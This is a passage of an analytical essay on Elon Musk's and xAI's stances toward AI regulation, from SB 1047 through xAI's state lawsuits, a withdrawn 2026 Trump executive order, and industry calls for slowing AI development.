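Supporters responded by working with an opponent on a fairer version. In this September 2024 poll, Californians favored the bill by 62 percent to 25 percent. Alexander reported strong support among Democrats, Republicans and tech workers. A polling group sympathetic to the bill ran the survey and the opponent helped to test the arguments against it, according to The Guardian, whose article gives no sample size. Joint wording removes the most obvious source of bias, but many respondents were probably unfamiliar with the technical bill and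 reacting to a description they had just heard for the first time.

Other polls also found support for the bill, including a national one in which 80 percent said Newsom should sign it. The article's author acknowledged that groups sympathetic to the bill had commissioned or conducted all the statewide polls it cites. The 62 percent figure is the most trustworthy of them because an opponent of the bill was involved in that poll.

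Republican voters still appeared to favor AI safety rules in 2026, according to a poll by the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter. Kahn reported that 79 percent of the Republicans polled wanted the government to test AI models for safety before release, and 87 percent wanted it to have the power to block models that threaten national security. The institute campaigns for such rules and published the poll on 22 May, the day after Trump postponed an order on voluntary pre-release review. A neutral pollster might have found less support, but the margins are wide enough that a majority would probably still have favored the rules.

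Earlier that week Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and more than 60 other Trump supporters had signed an open letter asking the president to have powerful models tested and approved before release. The letter was organized by Humans First, a conservative group. The signatories wanted more than SB 1047 would have required. Their letter shows that a Trump supporter could favor strict AI rules without breaking with the rest of Trump's coalition, but it is not evidence of how investors divided, because the signatories are activists. Musk's position on AI regulation in August 2024 was closer to Bannon's than to Andreessen's.

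### What a single exception can refute

Musk backed Trump and supported SB 1047, so it is false that every technology leader who backed Trump opposed AI rules. His reasons for supporting the bill, and the number of others who opposed AI rules, don't change that.

Musk's example cannot refute the claim that fear of AI rules moved some investors to Trump, because his reasons for backing Trump have no bearing on Andreessen's. The claim could be true even if Andreessen were the only investor it described. Disproving it would require showing that AI made no difference to any of the investors who moved to Trump.

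Most people probably have in mind a claim between these two, that investors who backed Trump tended to oppose AI rules. Musk's support for SB 1047 doesn't disprove that. If 19 out of 20 such investors had opposed the bill and Musk had been the only exception, the tendency would still have been very strong. Nobody has done that count, so the strength of the tendency is unknown, and one investor's position can't establish it, however famous he is.

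Andreessen's testimony directly supports the causal claim, because he is one of the people it is about. But he gave it after making his choice and cited other grievances too, and people often simplify their reasons in hindsight. Still, AI policy was already prominent in the July 2024 podcast, so he did not first add it as a reason after the election.

Conway and Hoffman are a better test than Musk of the claim that fear of AI regulation moved investors to Trump. Musk supported SB 1047, so his choice of Trump is little evidence of how fear of such a bill affects an investor. Conway and Hoffman opposed the bill and stayed with the Democrats, so opposition to AI rules was not enough to move an investor to Trump. A defender of the claim can reasonably reply that AI rules moved investors only in combination with other grievances, such as crypto and taxes, which would make AI one cause among several.

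SB 1047 in particular is unlikely to have led investors to support Trump. Those who wanted to stop the bill did not need him, because the Democrats Pelosi, Khanna and Lofgren opposed it and a Democratic governor later vetoed it. Andreessen and Horowitz could not have known this when they endorsed Trump in July, but they were complaining then about Biden's AI policies, not SB 1047.

Donation records from before the endorsements could help test the causal claim. If investors with large AI holdings began giving to Republicans soon after Biden issued his AI order in October 2023, and similar investors without such holdings did not, that would support the claim much more strongly than anyone's recollections. The comparison would have to separate the effect of AI holdings from that of crypto holdings, since a16z had large investments in both.

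### Money instead of party

Financial interest may explain the positions on SB 1047 better than party does. Conway and Andreessen backed different parties, but both had money in AI. Conway owned stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral, according to Transformer. Martin Casado, the a16z partner who argued most forcefully against the bill, admitted to a conflict of interest after the veto. "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias, right?" he said in a talk reported in *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation* (Brice, 2024). He said he had been driving the debate but thought academics and technologists should do so in future.

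Casado's main objection was that holding developers liable for what others do with their models would depart from 30 to 40 years of software policy. An investor with no AI holdings could make the same argument, and any bias he had would not make it wrong. Alexander, who had no sympathy for Conway's position, doubted that money explained it. He wrote that Conway had no more invested in AI than many other people and may simply have believed that the bill would hold back innovation.

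The size of a startup's financial stake also doesn't predict whether it objected to the bill. The bill's cost thresholds exempted small developers, yet startups and their investors were among its loudest critics. They may have feared that developers such as Meta would stop releasing the open models that startups build on. That would be a real but indirect financial interest, and a theory that counts indirect interests can explain almost any position after the fact.

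Anthropic and Musk are the hardest cases to explain by financial interest. Anthropic would have borne costs under the bill, but cautiously supported it after winning changes that reduced them. Musk supported it without any known concession to xAI. His rivalry with OpenAI could have given him a financial motive, but if owning an AI company can lead a person either to support the bill or to oppose it, ownership doesn't help predict which. Before 26 August 2024, a forecaster who knew only Musk's party preference or only his investments would have expected him to oppose SB 1047.

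## What Musk and xAI have done about AI rules since 2025

Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so xAI never had to comply with the bill Musk had endorsed. Other AI laws have since applied to xAI, and the company has sued three states. President Trump, whom Musk campaigned for, has opposed most such laws. In May 2026, several news organizations reported that Musk had helped stop a mild federal plan for testing AI models, which he denies. In September, he publicly agreed that AI development should slow down.

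### Positions on the rules of 2025

xAI's clearest statement on AI rules in 2025 concerned Europe. That July the European Union published a code of practice that AI developers can sign to show that they comply with its AI Act. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. xAI announced on X that it would sign only the safety chapter, and it complained that other parts of the code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all three chapters, and Meta signed none.

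Much like SB 1047, the safety chapter requires developers of the most advanced models to assess severe risks, write down how they will limit them, and report serious incidents. Signing it added little to xAI's obligations, however, because the AI Act's own safety duties would have applied to the company anyway.

Musk's views on the two main American disputes of that year are harder to establish. In June 2025 he attacked the budget bill that contained the House's ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but he objected to its spending and debt, so his criticism doesn't show what he thought of the ban. It is also unclear whether he took a side on SB 53, Wiener's successor to SB 1047, which Newsom signed that September. SB 53 makes the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it omits SB 1047's audit and shutdown requirements. His opinion of SB 53 would be the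 best comparison with his August 2024 support for SB 1047, since the two bills address the same dangers.

### California's training-data law

Newsom signed another AI bill, AB 2013, the day before he vetoed SB 1047. It requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the data used to train generative AI systems that Californians can use. xAI sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect.

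xAI argued that its datasets "are valuable precisely because they are not public", and that AB 2013 would destroy trade secrets by giving competitors a look at them. It relied on the Fifth Amendment, which stops the government from taking private property without compensation, and on the First, on the ground that the state was forcing it to speak. Simpson, in *xAI v. Bonta*, warned that the case could end up invalidating or weakening "all kinds of transparency laws across the nation".

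On 5 March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), the judge wrote that xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry made it difficult to find that the company was likely to win. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Both sides were still filing briefs there in late July, according to *xAI v. Bonta*, a web page by the Knight Institute, a free-speech center at Columbia University that filed a brief against xAI's position.

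The trade-secret argument is compatible with support for SB 1047, which would have let developers redact trade secrets from the safety plans they published. The forced-speech argument is harder to reconcile with that support. SB 1047 would also have made companies publish documents they might have preferred to keep private, and a developer could have used xAI's reasoning to resist.

### Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination

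Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 covered AI systems that make or substantially influence important decisions about people, such as who gets a mortgage, a job or a college place. Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", disclose how they tested for bias, and tell the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that a system had discriminated or probably would. Each violation could have cost $20,000, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*.

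xAI sued on 9 April 2026, before the law took effect, and made six constitutional claims. Its main argument was that building an AI model is a form of expression, so that a state which makes a company change its training data or instructions to suit the state's idea of fairness is dictating speech. It also argued that key terms were too vague, that the law would govern transactions outside Colorado, and that it applied a racial double standard, because it exempted discrimination meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

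The Justice Department joined the suit on 24 April and focused on that exemption and on the duty to prevent unintended differences between groups. In a Justice Department statement (2026), Harmeet Dhillon, who runs its civil rights division, called it illegal for a state to make AI companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology". Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* reported that the department had never before intervened against a state AI law, and that Colorado's was the only such law Trump's December 2025 order had singled out.

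Three days later a magistrate judge barred Colorado from enforcing the law. According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had joined xAI in asking for the pause, and the judge granted it mainly to save the parties the cost of litigating. No judge has decided whether the law was constitutional. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux*, a law firm's summary, describes the order as a federal court blocking enforcement, which makes it sound like a victory on the merits.

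Weiser had reason to agree, because he had called the law "really problematic" himself. KUNC (2026) reported that Governor Jared Polis and other leading Colorado Democrats had pressed the legislature to delay it, and that xAI quoted their doubts in its complaint. The month before xAI sued, a working group that Polis convened had published a plan to revise the law. It is therefore hard to credit xAI with the law's repeal, or to see the suit as a Republican attack on a law Democrats were defending.

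The replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, became law on 14 May. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the new law dropped the duty of care, the risk assessments and the reports to the attorney general. Companies must instead give notice when automated technology materially influences an important decision, and people who receive an unfavorable decision get limited rights. The civil liberties group EPIC thought these changes might make some or all of xAI's claims moot, so that a court would no longer need to decide them.

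The suit is still open, though. The judge's order also bars Weiser from enforcing the replacement law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI has not had to make that request yet. Its deadline is 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules, and the state scheduled a hearing on the proposed rules for 26 October, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). By mid-November xAI had filed neither an injunction request nor a new complaint. Colorado may therefore start 2027 with an AI law in effect that its attorney general cannot enforce.

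### Minnesota's ban on "nudification"

xAI's third suit concerns a harm that is much easier to picture. Minnesota banned AI tools that turn an image of a person into a realistic nude, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the ban took effect, arguing that it restricted speech because of its content and swept too broadly.

AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that the judge refused xAI an emergency order on 31 July and a preliminary injunction on 4 September, mainly because the company had waited almost three months after the ban became law. He did not consider whether the ban was constitutional, but he found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests weighed heavily in the state's favor, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. xAI appealed on 4 September.

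In his post endorsing SB 1047, Musk said he favored regulating AI the way governments regulate any product that might endanger the public. Minnesota's ban is a fairly ordinary example of such regulation, so xAI's suit against it fits that principle less well than his support for SB 1047 did. Still, xAI may be right that the legislature drafted the ban badly, and a person can support product safety rules while objecting to one that restricts lawful speech.

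### The order Trump called off

Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May 2026, with technology executives attending. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days of access to the most powerful models before their release. Participation would have been voluntary, and the draft specified that it should not be read as a licensing requirement. Trump called off the signing hours before the ceremony. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters, adding that he did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

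Semafor, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Musk, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks had persuaded the White House to drop the order, and that their arguments had convinced officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. The Washington Post reported that last-minute calls from the three men had convinced Trump himself. Musk replied on X, "This is false." He wrote that he still didn't know what was in the order and that the president "only spoke to me after declining to sign" (Pigman, 2026, *Who killed Trump's AI order?*). Meta also said that Zuckerberg spoke to Trump only after the president had declined to sign.

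According to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, all three men spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk's version could still be true if Trump decided early on Thursday and talked to him later that morning. Axios had published details of the order that week, so it is somewhat surprising that Musk didn't know what was in it, but a busy person could have missed them.

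The evidence about Sacks is stronger. Politico and others reported that he began to worry on Wednesday night that voluntary reviews might one day become compulsory, and called Trump the next morning without warning White House staff. One of Axios' sources said Sacks "hated" the order, but that it was delayed mainly because Trump "just hates regulation". If that source is right, Trump needed little persuading from anyone.

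The reports about Musk all rely on anonymous sources, who may be the same few people, and Musk had an obvious interest in denying the reports. His denial covers only what he knew and when he spoke to Trump, not whether he would have supported the order. Phone records could show when they spoke, but nobody has published any.

Trump signed a similar order on 2 June without a ceremony. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order*, reported that it gives the government up to 30 days to examine a model, a third of the time in the May draft, and that participation is still voluntary. The director of the National Security Agency leads the process of deciding which models qualify. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. The shorter limit partly met the request of some companies, which had wanted 14 days. SB 1047 would have made testing compulsory but left it to the developers.

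### "Dario is right"

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", which argued that AI companies should increase their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could catch up. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the leading companies with the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries coordinate, and that governments eventually reach an agreement that includes China.

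Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." *Dario Is Right*, a critical commentary by Grech (2026), called these "three words that cost Elon Musk nothing". The criticism is harsh but partly fair, because Musk's reply contained no promise about xAI. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, an Associated Press article (Huamani, 2026), named only Anthropic and OpenAI as having committed to outside evaluators.

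Axios' report on that weekend, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), described the leading companies' agreement as a startling change of position. Axios also said that Musk had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown. That can be true only of recent calls, because he signed the 2023 pause letter, which asked for more than Amodei did.

Sacks, who had by then left his post as Trump's AI adviser, did not object to companies slowing down. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reported that he told them to go ahead and to stop asking for anything in return. He objected to a system of government approval and wanted product liability, the threat of lawsuits over harm, to keep companies careful. (Liability was what Casado of a16z had objected to in SB 1047, so opponents of AI regulation on the tech right do not all want the same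 thing.)

Trump rejected the idea more completely. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that he blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that "won't happen". The next day he called the case for a slowdown a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Grech noted that by 17 September Musk had not defended the position he had endorsed.

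Twelve days later Musk, Amodei, Zuckerberg and the heads of Google and Nvidia went to the White House and signed an accord with Trump. OpenAI's president signed for OpenAI. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies agreed to set up strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a committee of each company's board review the results. The signatories acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. The accord is voluntary for now, and Trump described it as "morally binding".

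SB 1047 would also have required an outside audit every year, so Musk has now agreed to part of what he endorsed in 2024, without the penalties. But his signature is weak evidence of his own views, because Zuckerberg also signed, two weeks after arguing against a coordinated slowdown.

### Two readings of Musk's conduct

One explanation is that Musk favors rules meant to prevent catastrophes and opposes rules about disclosure, discrimination and content. A less generous one is that he says he favors regulation but resists it when it binds xAI. The table lists the cases relevant to judging between the two.

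| Rule or proposal | Mainly about catastrophic risk? | Binding on xAI? | What Musk or xAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Yes | It would have been | Supported it |
| EU code, safety chapter (2025) | Yes | Voluntary, but tied to a binding law | Signed |
| EU code, other chapters (2025) | No | Voluntary, but tied to a binding law | Declined to sign |
| California AB 2013 | No | Yes | Sued |
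| Colorado SB 24-205 | No | It would have been | Sued |
| Minnesota nudification ban | No | Yes | Sued |
| Federal review order (May 2026) | Partly | No | Reportedly opposed it; Musk denies this |
| Amodei's slowdown proposal (2026) | Yes | No | Agreed |
| White House accord (2026) | Partly | No | Signed |

The catastrophe explanation fits nearly every row. The best evidence for it is that xAI faced all three chapters of the EU code at once and accepted only the one on safety. None of xAI's three lawsuits challenges SB 53, the law most like SB 1047. The explanation fits the May order poorly, if the reports are right. That order was voluntary and concerned dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI supported it, so Musk should have welcomed it if he cared more about safety than about his rivalry with Altman.

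The self-interest explanation also fits most of the table. Musk has supported safety with a post, a signature and a three-word statement, while xAI has paid lawyers to fight laws that would constrain its products. SB 1047 is the main problem for this explanation. When Musk endorsed the bill, it had a good chance of becoming law, and xAI had the money and computing power to train a model the bill would have covered. He could not have known that Newsom would veto it. Someone who only wanted to look responsible could have called for a federal law instead, as OpenAI did.

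The catastrophe explanation does somewhat better, mostly because it can account for SB 1047 and the EU code without assuming that Musk miscalculated. But the cases don't separate the two explanations well. SB 1047 is the only catastrophe rule in the table that would have placed a large new burden on xAI, and every law that xAI attacked was both binding and about something other than catastrophe. Musk's position on the Senate draft that would let the federal government stop the release of an unsafe model may be a better test, because the draft is about catastrophe and would bind xAI. A decision by xAI to admit outside evaluators on the terms that Anthropic and OpenAI have accepted would also be informative.

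### Did Trump's technology allies get the result they wanted?

In Musk's case, Colorado is the best evidence for one part of the realignment claim, that investors allied with Trump drove the push to override state AI laws. xAI, owned by one of Trump's largest backers, sued Colorado over its AI law. The Justice Department joined the suit 15 days later, and the state agreed that same day to hold off enforcing the law.

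But Trump had named the Colorado law as a target four months before xAI sued, so the lawsuit did not put it on the administration's list. xAI's constitutional claims also differed from federal preemption. The company argued that Colorado had violated rights that no legislature may violate, and a court that accepted its First Amendment argument could apply the same reasoning to a law passed by Congress. The suits show that Musk's company has worked to defeat particular state laws, but not that he wants the federal government to stop states from regulating AI altogether. His support for SB 1047 is evidence that he did not want that in 2024.

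The claim about results fits Sacks much better than Musk. Sacks was an investor before he became Trump's AI adviser. He publicly defended the Colorado intervention and reportedly called the president on the morning the May order collapsed. But even his influence was limited, since Trump signed a shorter version of the order 12 days later. When Musk sided with Amodei and Altman in September on slowing down AI, Trump dismissed the idea within two days.
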